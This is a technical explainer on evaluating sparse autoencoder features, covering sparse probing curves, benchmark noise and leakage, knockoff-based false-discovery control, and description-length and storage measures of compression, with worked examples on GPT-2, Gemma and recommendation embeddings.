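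The experimenter then fits a logistic regression to the selected features, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training texts. The experimenter scores the probe on held-out texts and repeats the procedure for several values of $k$ to get the curve. The held-out score can dip as $k$ increases, because a feature that adds no information still gives the probe another way to fit noise.

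### From neurons to SAE features

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied $k$-sparse probes to individual neurons. They tested more than 100 properties of text on seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, detecting a property such as the compound "social security" took a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated text. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code.

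Besides the difference in means, Gurnee and colleagues considered ranking neurons by their mutual information with the label, or by their weights in a dense probe whose penalty pushes most weights to zero. They added two methods that choose neurons jointly. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats until $k$ are left. Optimal sparse probing uses an exact algorithm to find the best set of $k$, which is feasible only for small $k$. Both methods start by discarding neurons with small differences in means, so the exact algorithm finds the best set only among the neurons that remain.

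The measured number of features also depends on the negative examples, which are the texts that lack the concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. A neuron that responds to anything political will appear to detect politicians if the negative examples are all names of other people, and so will a neuron that responds to any person if the negative examples are random words. Precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the probe finds) help diagnose such mismatches. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things, while the reverse suggests something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French.

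Gao and colleagues carried the idea over to SAEs with a metric called probe loss. For each of 61 labelled tasks, they fitted a one-feature logistic probe to every feature in the dictionary and kept the lowest cross-entropy:

$$\min_{j,\,w,\,b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-C \log \sigma(w z_j + b) - (1 - C) \log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_j + b)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $C$ is the label, 0 or 1. Probe loss needs no ranking rule, because it tries every feature. It covers only $k = 1$, however, so it cannot distinguish a concept that the SAE has missed from one that it has split between two features.

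Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made sparse probing part of a standard test suite for SAEs. The suite has 35 yes-or-no probing tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. The protocol averages the code over each text's tokens, ranks features by the difference in means between the two classes, and uses the top $k$ features, where $k$ is 1, 2 or 5. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on $k = 1$, since a person looking for a nameable feature wants only one.

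At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a probe on $k$ raw coordinates of the activation scored 0.65, and every SAE clearly beat it. But the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues had called their own probe metric "quite noisy" even with 61 datasets.

### How far to trust a point on the curve

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the benchmark's noise by running it five times on one SAE with 65,000 features, changing only the random seed. At $k = 1$ the accuracy averaged 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.009. If a researcher tests two SAEs once each, their scores have to differ by about 3.93 standard deviations, or 0.035, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The multiplier is this large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. At $k = 5$ the threshold falls to 0.012.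 A newer variant, which uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes the regularisation by cross-validation, lowers the threshold at $k = 1$ to 0.004. Chanin found this variant to be the most reliable metric in the audit.

The baseline matters as much as the noise, because even random features can score well above guessing. Chanin replaced the weights of a trained SAE with random ones and set its threshold so that L0 stayed about the same. On a reduced set of tasks, five features of the random SAE reached an accuracy of 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained SAE. If the classes are balanced, so that guessing gives 0.5, the random features achieved 68% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. This is partly because the features are selected from 16,000 random directions, some of which will line up with almost any concept by chance.

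Another of Chanin's controls shuffled the decoder directions, which made the SAE's reconstructions useless. The probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857 because the probe uses only the encoder's output. A good curve is therefore not evidence that a feature's direction in activation space is correct.

The choice of $k$ affects which SAEs look best. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from known directions, so the learned directions could be compared with the true ones. At $k = 16$, probes for single known properties were more than 99% accurate for almost every SAE, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The rank correlation between probing accuracy and this similarity was 0.70 at $k = 1$, 0.76 at $k = 4$ and 0.49 at $k = 16$. For a set of closely related SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the rankings at $k = 1$ and $k = 10$ had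 a correlation of −0.4. Reporting the whole curve avoids relying on a single value of $k$ that may favour a particular SAE.

### Retention and concentration

The curve combines two properties of a code, retention and concentration. Retention is the full code's score relative to the dense probe's, and it measures how much information about the concept survives encoding. Concentration compares the probe on $k$ features with the probe on the full code, so it measures how few features hold the surviving information. Rotating the activation into new coordinates would retain all the information but might leave it spread across many coordinates. If an SAE loses most of the information about a concept and one feature holds the rest, concentration is perfect but retention is poor.

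*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) reports both ratios for an SAE that activates more features on texts it predicts to be complex. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, its retention ratio is about 0.997, and one feature reaches about 82% of the full code's accuracy. The paper describes the numerator of the retention ratio both as accuracy with all SAE activations and as accuracy with reconstructed activations. These inputs differ, and a linear probe can do better on the code than on the reconstruction. For a Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries of increasing size, the retention ratio slightly exceeds 1. Yao and colleagues suggest that the encoding removes noise or reorganises the features. This is possible because encoding can increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information.

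The 82% is a ratio of raw accuracies, and such ratios do not start at zero. Suppose that the full code is 95% accurate on a balanced concept, so that the single feature is 78% accurate. A feature with no information would be 50% accurate, which is already 53% of the full code's accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts the score that guessing would achieve:

$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{\text{score}(k) - 0.5}{\text{score}(\text{full}) - 0.5}$$

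By this measure, the single feature in the example keeps 62% of the full code's advantage over chance. The formula works for AUC with any concept and for accuracy with balanced concepts. The correction barely changes retention ratios close to 1. For example, when the dense probe has 95% accuracy, a ratio of 0.997 becomes 0.994.

### Stopping at 95%

Some applications need a single number of features instead of a curve. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, wanted to find the features for a named object in an image generator, SDXL, in order to remove the object from pictures or insert it into them. ESSI uses segmentation masks to label each patch of an image as inside or outside the object. It ranks features by the share of total activation they take up on the object, minus their share on other objects. It then selects

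$$k^{*} = \min\{\,k \le 64 : \mathrm{acc}(k) \ge 0.95 \cdot \mathrm{acc}(\text{full})\,\}$$

where both accuracies come from a held-out fifth of the images. If no set of up to 64 features reaches the target, ESSI uses 64, so a reported value of 64 may mean that the concept needs more.

ESSI finds $k^{*}$ by binary search, testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding half of it each time. This takes about six probes instead of up to 64, but it works only if accuracy never falls as $k$ grows. If accuracy dips at an intermediate $k$, the search can discard a smaller set that meets the target. Baker acknowledges the assumption and logs every value tested.

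The target is also easier to reach for concepts that the full code detects badly. On balanced classes, a probe that reaches 95% of the full code's accuracy keeps 90% of the advantage over guessing when that accuracy is 0.99, but only 70% when it is 0.60. Unbalanced classes can make the target meaningless. If an object covers a tenth of the patches, a probe that labels every patch "outside" is 90% accurate. If the full code is 94% accurate, the target is 89.3%, so this useless probe would pass. Applying the 95% to the advantage over guessing, or using AUC, would avoid the problem.

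### Predicting GPT-2's failures

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gives a complete curve for Bloom's SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The concept is whether the model is about to answer incorrectly. Each of 300 prompts mentions two people and stops where the model should name the recipient. For example, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It was right on 239 prompts and wrong on 61.

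For each prompt, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged the sparse code over the last three tokens. They ranked all 24,576 features by the absolute value of Cohen's $d$ between failures and successes, and fitted logistic regressions to the top features. The AUCs come from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, once for each part. The last two columns below apply the share formula, using as the reference first the full code and then the dense activation.

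| Input to the probe | AUC | Standard deviation over folds | Share of full code's above-chance AUC | Share of dense above-chance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.839 | 0.035 | 78% | 79% |
| 5 features | 0.838 | 0.034 | 78% | 79% |
| 10 features | 0.837 | 0.036 | 78% | 79% |
| 20 features | 0.872 | 0.032 | 86% | 87% |
| 50 features | 0.920 | 0.017 | 97% | 98% |
| 100 features | 0.927 | 0.011 | 99% | 100% |
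| All 24,576 features | 0.933 | 0.017 | 100% | 101% |
| Dense activation (768 numbers) | 0.929 | 0.023 | 99% | 100% |

The full code retains all of the concept information, within noise, since the scores of 0.933 and 0.929 differ by far less than the variation between folds. That information is highly but not extremely concentrated. One feature provides 78% of the full code's advantage over guessing, and about 50 features provide nearly all of it.

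The number of features needed depends heavily on the target. Reaching 95% of the full code's AUC, or 0.886, takes 50 features on this grid, while reaching 89%, or 0.830, takes only one. The flat stretch also shows how binary search can fail. If the target were 0.8385, one feature would reach it, but a binary search over the six set sizes would test 10 first, fall short because of a dip far too small to be meaningful, discard everything smaller and settle on 20.

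### Why ten features add nothing to one

The top feature, number 17,491, is automatically labeled as a detector of cryptographic keys. It was active on 45 prompts, and GPT-2 failed on 42 of them. The counts are the same for the prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". With the other seven objects, which included a drink, a book and a ball, GPT-2 failed on only 19 of 255 prompts.

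The AUC of 0.839 follows almost entirely from these counts. Suppose a probe's inputs reveal only whether the prompt mentions keys. It gives one score to prompts that do and a lower score to the rest, and ties count as half in the AUC. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{42}{61} - \frac{3}{239}\right) = 0.838$$

Adding more features that respond only to "the keys" cannot improve on this. The audit did not test whether the top ten features are redundant, but its figures suggest they are. All ten have effect sizes between 2.66 and 2.93 and barely activate on successes. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis without the keys prompts, only 5 features passed their significance test, down from 146. A ranking that scores each feature separately puts such near-copies together at the top.

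To score much above 0.838, a probe has to separate the 19 other failures from the 236 other successes. They form 4,484 of the 14,579 pairs of a failure and a success, or 31%. A probe that ordered these pairs at random would stay at 0.838. If it ordered the remaining pairs as before, the 100-feature probe would need to order about 79% of these correctly to reach 0.927. The curve therefore combines an easy signal that takes one feature with a weaker one that takes dozens. A method that selected features jointly might capture the weaker signal with far fewer features, because it would not fill nine places with copies. Fifty features is an upper limit on what this code requires, and that number partly reflects the ranking rule.

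### Ablation and repeated seeds

To test whether feature 17,491 causes the failures it predicts, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted its contribution from the activation at every token of the 45 keys prompts and let the model answer again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change. The test rules out the simplest causal account, in which removing this one feature at this layer repairs the answer, but not a joint effect of several features. Near-copies of the feature would also have left much of the same signal in place.

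They also generated four new sets of 300 prompts, each with a different random seed. GPT-2 failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the keys prompts in every set, so the weakness is real. But feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two of the new sets, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. All three were in the original top ten, as expected if the features are nearly interchangeable. The features in a small sufficient set can therefore change from one prompt set to another even when the number needed stays about the same.

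### How selection leakage flatters small sets

Cross-validation gives a fair score only if the test fold is not used to build the probe, and choosing the features is part of building it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe a fixed list of top features, ranked by effect sizes computed over all 300 trials. They then cross-validated the regression on that list. The labels of every test fold were therefore used to choose the features, although the regression weights came only from the training folds.

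A calculation with pure noise shows how much this can matter. Suppose that all 24,576 features were independent, normally distributed and unrelated to failure. With 61 failures and 239 successes, the observed effect size of each would vary around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{61} + \tfrac{1}{239}} = 0.143$$

The largest of so many differences would typically be about 4.2 standard deviations from zero, giving $|d| \approx 0.6$. This difference comes from chance variation in all five folds, so the feature would seem to work in each test fold too, with an AUC of about 0.66. The ten best noise features together would reach an AUC of nearly 0.9. Ranking the features again for each split, using only the training folds, would bring both AUCs back to about 0.5.

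Leakage inflates the scores of small selected feature sets but not those of the probes on the full code and the dense activation, which involve no selection. This makes the code look more concentrated than it is. More data weakens the effect. With 4,000 texts split evenly between the classes, the best noise feature would have an effect size of only about 0.13 and an AUC of 0.54.

Selection bias in the GPT-2 audit probably varies with the number of features. It should be negligible at $k = 1$, since an effect size of 2.93 is far larger than noise produces and the counts of keys prompts account for the AUC. The top 100 features all have effect sizes above 0.8, so they are not simply the kind of noise in the calculation either. But the improvement from 10 to 100 features depends mainly on 19 failures, all of which were used to rank the features. The match between 100 features (0.927) and the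 dense activation (0.929) is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

ESSI has a milder version of the same flaw, because Baker ranks features on all the images before setting a fifth aside. But the ranking compares the object with other objects, while the probe compares it with its own background, so chance patterns that affect the ranking are less likely to improve the probe's results.

### Knockoffs as a check on false discoveries

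Ranking features within the training data keeps the selection from inflating the score, but the selected set may still contain features chosen by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs to limit the share of such features. The method gives each feature an artificial copy, called its knockoff. Swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do. The experimenter generates the knockoffs without using the labels, so they add no information about the concept.

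A penalised logistic regression then receives the features and knockoffs together. For feature $j$, let $\beta_j$ be its weight and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff. The statistic is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useful feature should outweigh its knockoff and have a large positive $W_j$. For an irrelevant feature, the original and the copy are equally likely to come out ahead, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones lie at or above $t$. Call the first of these counts $N_{-}(t)$, and let $N_{+}(t)$ be the number of features with a statistic of at least $t$. The method tries the observed sizes of the statistics as values of $t$ and takes as its threshold the smallest one for which

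$$1 + N_{-}(t) \le q \, N_{+}(t)$$

It then selects every feature whose statistic reaches the threshold. If the assumptions hold, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features is at most $q$.

Enkhbayar applied this to positive and negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences and an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M. Because the method needs a reliable estimate of how the features vary together, the test covered only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula allows this only if at most 11 features had a statistic of −0.158 or lower.

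The guarantee requires knockoffs with the right distribution, and Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian model. SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, while Gaussian copies can be negative and are almost never exactly zero, so the 10% limit is approximate at best. The method controls false discoveries but not misses, so it does not support the conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no signal. The third-strongest feature in the results fired on only 5.2% of the sentences, so filtering by average activation may also have removed other rare but informative features. The reported accuracy of 77.4% comes from the training data, so the experiment does not show how well the selected features would classify new reviews.

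The count of 129 estimates how many features make a detectable contribution, whereas $k$ on the performance curve is the smallest number of features that reaches a given score. Near-copies can make the count higher or lower than $k$, because Model-X knockoffs treat a feature as irrelevant if it adds nothing once the others are known. In the GPT-2 audit, one keys feature is enough for an AUC of 0.839, but each of the ten keys features adds almost nothing to the other nine, so a knockoff test might select none of them. Grouping features that fire on the same texts before the test would reduce this risk.

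## Compression ratio in coordinates and in bits

The compression ratio of a sparse code depends on what a researcher counts. A coordinate ratio divides the number of coordinates in the activation by a count of features. A bit ratio divides the bits needed to send the activation by the bits needed to send the code. For Bloom's SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where activations have 768 coordinates, these ratios range from 0.03 to 768.

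| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All features in the dictionary, $d/D$ | 768 / 24,576 | 0.03 |
| Features active on an average token, $d/L_0$ | 768 / 65 | 11.8 |
| Features in a 50-feature probe, $d/k$ | 768 / 50 | 15.4 |
| Features in a one-feature probe, $d/k$ | 768 / 1 | 768 |
| Bits per token | 5,376 / 1,405 | 3.8 |

The code is 32 times as wide as the activation. The ratio $d/L_0$ counts only the nonzero values, so it leaves out the bits needed to record which features they belong to. The ratio $d/k$ does not measure compression of the activation, because 50 features chosen to detect one concept are not enough to reconstruct it.

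Counting active features is reasonable when the dictionaries have the same width. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses the number of active features as the rate (the amount of data needed to send the code) and the mean squared error as the distortion. Comparing a sparse code with a dense activation requires measuring both in bits.

### A value and an address

In a dense activation, position identifies each number: the 300th number belongs to neuron 300. A sparse code saves space by leaving out the zeros, but the remaining numbers then lose their positions. The sender has to transmit an address with each value to show which feature it belongs to. Picking one of $D$ features takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If each value takes $B$ bits, Ayonrinde and colleagues get an upper bound on the description length of one activation:

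$$\text{bits per token} \le L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The GPT-2 calculation uses $L_0 = 65$ active features, a dictionary of $D = 25{,}000$ features and $B = 7$ bits per value. Each active feature needs 14.6 bits for its address and 7 for its value, or 21.6 bits in total, so the whole code takes about 1,405 bits. Addresses account for two-thirds of this. The dense activation needs no addresses and takes $768 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ bits, which gives the ratio of 3.8.

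Using seven bits for each dense activation slightly understates the compression ratio. Ayonrinde and colleagues start from 8-bit numbers and drop the sign bit because SAE features are never negative. Dense activations can be negative, so at the same precision they would need all eight bits, or 6,144 bits in total, and the ratio would be 4.4.

By the same bound, a code from this dictionary with more than 248 active features would be longer than the dense activation. Doubling the dictionary's width adds one bit to every address, or 65 bits per token, so the wider dictionary shortens the code only if it reaches the same error with at least three fewer active features.

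### Removing the order and using the frequencies

A list of addresses has an order, and the decoder does not need it, because adding up the same features in any order gives the same reconstruction. There are $65!$ ways to order 65 features, so the list contains $\log_2 65! \approx 302$ unnecessary bits. A code that identifies only the set takes

$$\log_2 \binom{25{,}000}{65} + 65 \times 7 \approx 648 + 455 = 1{,}103 \text{ bits}$$

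and the ratio rises to 4.9. The sender also has to state how many features are active, which adds a few bits.

Entropy coding saves further bits by giving common events shorter codewords than rare ones. One way to apply it is to send an on-off signal for each of the 25,000 features. If all of them fire equally often, each is active on 0.26% of tokens, and its signal has an entropy of 0.026 bits. The total is about 652 bits, almost the same as for the unordered set. Real features fire at unequal rates, which lowers the total. If 1,000 features accounted for half of all activity and the other 24,000 for the rest, the signals would take about 563 bits. Entropy coding can also shorten the values, since some strengths are more common than others.

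Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore define the description length, after rounding the values, as a sum of entropies:

$$\mathrm{DL}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} H(z_i)$$

(Entropy can also measure how evenly a set of features shares the total activation, which is how *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) arrives at a number of effective features.)

The sum is still an upper bound on the number of bits the best possible code would need. Features that tend to fire together carry overlapping information, so a code that treated them jointly would be shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such codes because they want explanations to have a property they call independent additivity, meaning that a person can understand each feature separately and then combine the results. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress activations further, but nobody could then interpret one entry of the code without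 looking at the others.

### The one-hot figure

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the bound to argue that a code should be sparse but not too sparse. The two extremes are the dense activation and a one-hot code, in which each possible activation has its own dictionary entry and only that entry is active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's input sequences were 128 tokens long, so they set the one-hot dictionary's size to $D = 50{,}257^{128}$. The address of the active entry then takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits.

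The paper reports 13,993 bits for this code, but its formula gives $1 \times (7 + 1{,}999) = 2{,}006$. The reported figure is $7 \times 1{,}999$, which multiplies the value length by the address length instead of adding them. The forum version has the same figure, and the paper's listing showed no revision as of February 2025.

With the correct figure, the SAE code is still the shortest of the three, but the one-hot code is 1.4 times as long instead of ten times. The one-hot code is also much shorter than the dense activation, whereas with the original figure it was the longest of the three.

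Even 2,006 bits is too high, because it is calculated as if every token sequence were equally likely. GPT-2's prediction loss of 3.3 nats is about 4.8 bits per token, so entropy coding based on its predictions would send a typical 128-token text in about 610 bits, well below the SAE's 1,103. A receiver who had GPT-2 could run it on the text and recover the activation exactly.

A smaller one-hot dictionary makes the problem even clearer. If it has one entry for each of the 300 million tokens the SAE was trained on, an address takes only 28 bits, and no value is needed because the entry is the activation itself. This code would compress the training data better than any SAE if the dictionary did not have to be sent. But at 5,376 bits per entry and one entry per token, sending the dictionary takes as many bits as sending the dense activations. The case against extreme sparsity therefore depends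 on the bits needed to send the dictionary, which the bound leaves out.

### What the dictionary costs

The receiver needs the decoder to turn a code back into an activation. At 25,000 features, 768 weights per feature and 7 bits per weight, the decoder takes about 134 million bits. The sparse code saves $5{,}376 - 1{,}405 = 3{,}971$ bits per token, so the total savings exceed the size of the decoder after roughly 34,000 tokens. Spread over the 300 million training tokens, the decoder adds less than half a bit per token.

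Ayonrinde and colleagues describe the full message as a two-part code made up of the decoder, sent once, and a sparse code for every activation. They then leave the decoder's bits out of the count because they assume there are very many activations. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* also leaves them out, but because the sender and receiver agree on the SAE's parameters in advance.

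Either assumption is reasonable for a published SAE that many people use on large amounts of text, but not for an SAE trained for one small dataset. Sending a dictionary for only the 900 activations in the GPT-2 failure experiment would add about 149,000 bits per activation. Comparisons between widths also need to include the dictionary's bits, as the one-hot code shows.

### Comparing codes at the same error

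A larger problem is that the ratio of 3.8 compares a lossy sparse code with a dense one that Ayonrinde and colleagues treat as lossless, as they acknowledge. Bloom's SAE loses 7.4% of the variance. Rounding each dense number to 7 bits loses only about 0.03%, if the 128 levels are spread over eight standard deviations.

A fair comparison would let the dense code lose 7.4% too. Rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies lossy compression, gives the price. To send a normally distributed number with variance $\sigma^2$ so that its mean squared error is $\delta$, the sender needs

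$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta} \text{ bits}$$

if $\sigma^2$ is larger than $\delta$, and no bits otherwise. Each additional bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. If all 768 dimensions had equal variance, an error of 7.4% would take 1.88 bits per dimension, or about 1,440 bits in total. The ratios then look very different:

| | Sparse code with ordered addresses (1,405 bits) | Sparse code without the order (1,103 bits) |
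|---|---|---|
| Dense code at 7 bits per number (5,376 bits) | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Dense code at the SAE's error (1,440 bits) | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Most of the apparent compression comes from allowing the sparse code a larger error. The size of the remainder is uncertain. Simple rounding followed by entropy coding needs up to about a quarter of a bit per number more than the theoretical minimum, which would add some 190 bits to the dense code. But the dense code is longest when all dimensions have equal variance. If half of the dimensions held 90% of the variance, it would need only about 1,160 bits. The sparse code could also be shorter, since its values may not need seven bits each. At five bits each, it would take about 970 bits.

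The two codes may therefore be similar in length at equal error. The SAE's advantage is that a person may be able to interpret its entries, not that it makes activations much smaller. The two codes can also lose different information even when their squared errors are equal.

### Choosing an SAE by description length

Description length is more useful for comparing SAEs with one another. Ayonrinde and colleagues turn it into a selection rule and call the result an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest adequate explanation. The procedure is:

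1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that stay within it.
3. Round the feature values as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Add up the entropies of the rounded features.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

In a test on the MNIST digits using BatchTopK SAEs with a target mean squared error of 0.015, about 5 bits per nonzero value were enough. Rounding the values to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001.

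Narrow SAEs with many active features gave long descriptions because they had many values to send. Their features were small fragments of digits or resembled principal components. Very wide SAEs with few active features also gave long descriptions, because each active feature's address took more bits. Their features looked like whole digits memorised from the training set. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features resembled longer line segments that could each be used in several digits.

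This is encouraging, because line segments are what a person might choose as parts of a digit. But it is a single small experiment on images, and the judgement that the features are better is based on how they look. Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where dead features became more common, but they did not test this systematically. Applying the method to a language model would mean training many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute.

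### When fewer active features make a longer code

Minimising L0 and minimising description length can lead to different dictionaries. One example is feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces a feature with several narrower ones. Some splits are useful, such as dividing a feature for mathematical terminology by branch of mathematics, but Ayonrinde and colleagues cite an unhelpful case in which an SAE learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

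Their example has two on-off properties, $A$ and $B$. One SAE has a feature for each and activates both when both properties are present. Another has three features: "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both". The two SAEs reconstruct equally well, and the three-feature version always has the lower L0, because it never needs more than one active feature. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the properties and $p_{AB}$ the probability that both are present. The description lengths are

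$$\mathrm{DL}_2 = h(p_A) + h(p_B), \qquad \mathrm{DL}_3 = h(p_{AB}) + h(p_A - p_{AB}) + h(p_B - p_{AB})$$

where $h$ is the binary entropy. Suppose each property is present 10% of the time.

| How often both are present | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

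Splitting gives "both" its own feature, which lowers L0. It lengthens the code when the properties are independent and shortens it when they usually occur together. For these probabilities, splitting starts to shorten the code at a correlation of about 0.16. A penalty on L0 would favour splitting in every case, even when it lengthens the code.

Hierarchies give another example. Every bird is an animal, so an SAE that minimises L0 will learn "bird" and "animal that is not a bird", which never fire together. A hierarchical code instead sends "animal" first and then, only if it is on, whether the animal is a bird. Suppose half of all inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds. The separate features have an L0 of 0.5 and take 1.62 bits. The hierarchical code has an L0 of 0.75 but takes 1.5 bits, because the bird signal needs no bits when there is no animal. Ordinary SAEs have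 no such structure, and Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building it in, for instance by having groups of features switch on together.

### Sparse blocks

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea. Its block-sparse featurizers replace single directions with blocks of $b$ directions, because some concepts vary in more than strength. Each block is either off or on, and when it is on, all $b$ of its coefficients can be nonzero. The orientation of a curve, for example, varies around a circle, which an ordinary SAE covers with many features that each respond to a narrow range of angles.

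Grouping features into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify which ones are active. Suppose a code has 48 active numbers out of 24,576. Identifying them as single features takes about 497 bits. If they come in 16 blocks of three, chosen from 8,192 blocks, identifying the blocks takes only 164 bits.

The cost of this saving is less freedom, because the code can no longer combine any 48 directions. To find out whether the trade is worthwhile, Fel and colleagues count every part of the message at a fixed error $\delta$:

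$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2 \binom{G}{s} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N} L(\text{dictionary})$$

Here $G$ is the number of blocks and $s$ is the number active. $L_\delta(z)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the values in the active blocks, and $L_\delta(r)$ is the number needed to encode the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the code does not reconstruct. Both $L_\delta$ terms apply the rate–distortion formula above to the variance in each direction. The last term is the number of bits needed to encode the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens $N$.

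This corrects two weaknesses of the simple bound. It includes the bits needed to encode whatever a code fails to reconstruct, so all codes are compared at the same error. It also includes the bits needed to describe the dictionary, so wider dictionaries add more to the total. Each dictionary parameter adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits, where $N$ is the number of tokens, because more data justifies recording each parameter more precisely. At 300 million tokens, that is 14 bits per parameter, which would add 0.9 bits per token for an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary.

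Fel and colleagues chose $\delta$ by measuring how much error a task can tolerate. They rounded activations from DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and passed them to fixed linear probes. Image classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected until the error exceeded about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation needed an error of 10% or less to keep 95% of its accuracy.

Fel and colleagues then trained 288 featurizers of three types, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks and 8 to 64 active at a time. At the 20% error level, the type whose blocks consist of perpendicular directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity. Its best block size was between two and four and fell as the dictionary widened. For another type, with a freely trained encoder and decoder, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes good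 enough. The researchers warn that the minima are shallow, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any exact block size. These results are all for images, and language models may favour different sizes.

### Measured storage in search systems

Search and recommendation systems represent each document or product by an embedding, a single vector that they compare with others to find similar items. They store these embeddings as sparse codes, so the savings are measured in bytes on disk.

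*The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) describes CompressAE, an SAE used at the recommendation company Recombee. It turns a 768-number embedding into a code with 4,096 features, 32 of them active. Unlike most SAEs, it keeps negative values and is trained to preserve the angle between vectors, because the search compares angles.

The dense embedding stores 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 3,072 bytes. The sparse code stores a 4-byte value and a 4-byte address for each of its 32 active features, or 256 bytes. The coordinate ratio is 24, but the storage ratio is 12 because each active feature also needs an address. For 100 million items, the total falls from 307.2 GB to 25.6 GB. An address needs only 12 bits to identify one of 4,096 features, so using 12-bit addresses would raise the storage ratio to about 17.

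Kasalický and colleagues tested the effect on users, with about 8.5 million people in each group. They report click-through rates relative to those of an older 512-number embedding.

| Embedding | Size for 100 million items | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 768 numbers | 307.2 GB | +4.86% |
| Dense, shortened to 64 numbers | 25.6 GB | +1.89% |
| CompressAE, 32 active features | 25.6 GB | +3.44% |

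The shortened embedding comes from Matryoshka training, which arranges a dense vector so that its first few numbers work on their own. The sparse code did better at equal size. This comparison is fairer than a ratio alone because it holds storage constant and measures how well each code performs its intended task. The factor of 12 still depends on storing dense numbers at 32 bits. If they were rounded to 4 bits, as is common, the dense embedding would take 384 bytes, only 1.5 times as much as the sparse code. Rounding the sparse values too, and packing their addresses, would raise the ratio to six.

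*CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pushes sparsity much further. The method starts training with 64 active features and gradually reduces the number, which prevents most of the dictionary from going dead. It also uses labelled pairs of similar texts and retrains the embedding model. The original embedding has 4,096 numbers and averages 69.99 across six types of text task.

| Active features, or numbers kept | CSRv2 score | Matryoshka score | CSRv2 search time | Matryoshka search time |
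|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.3 | 33.8 | 0.23 ms | 1.40 ms |
| 4 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 0.37 ms | 1.43 ms |
| 64 | 68.1 | 61.5 | 3.22 ms | 3.97 ms |

A full dense search for one query against a million items takes 68.5 ms, and searching with two active features is about 300 times faster. The coordinate ratio is 2,048, nearly seven times the measured speedup.

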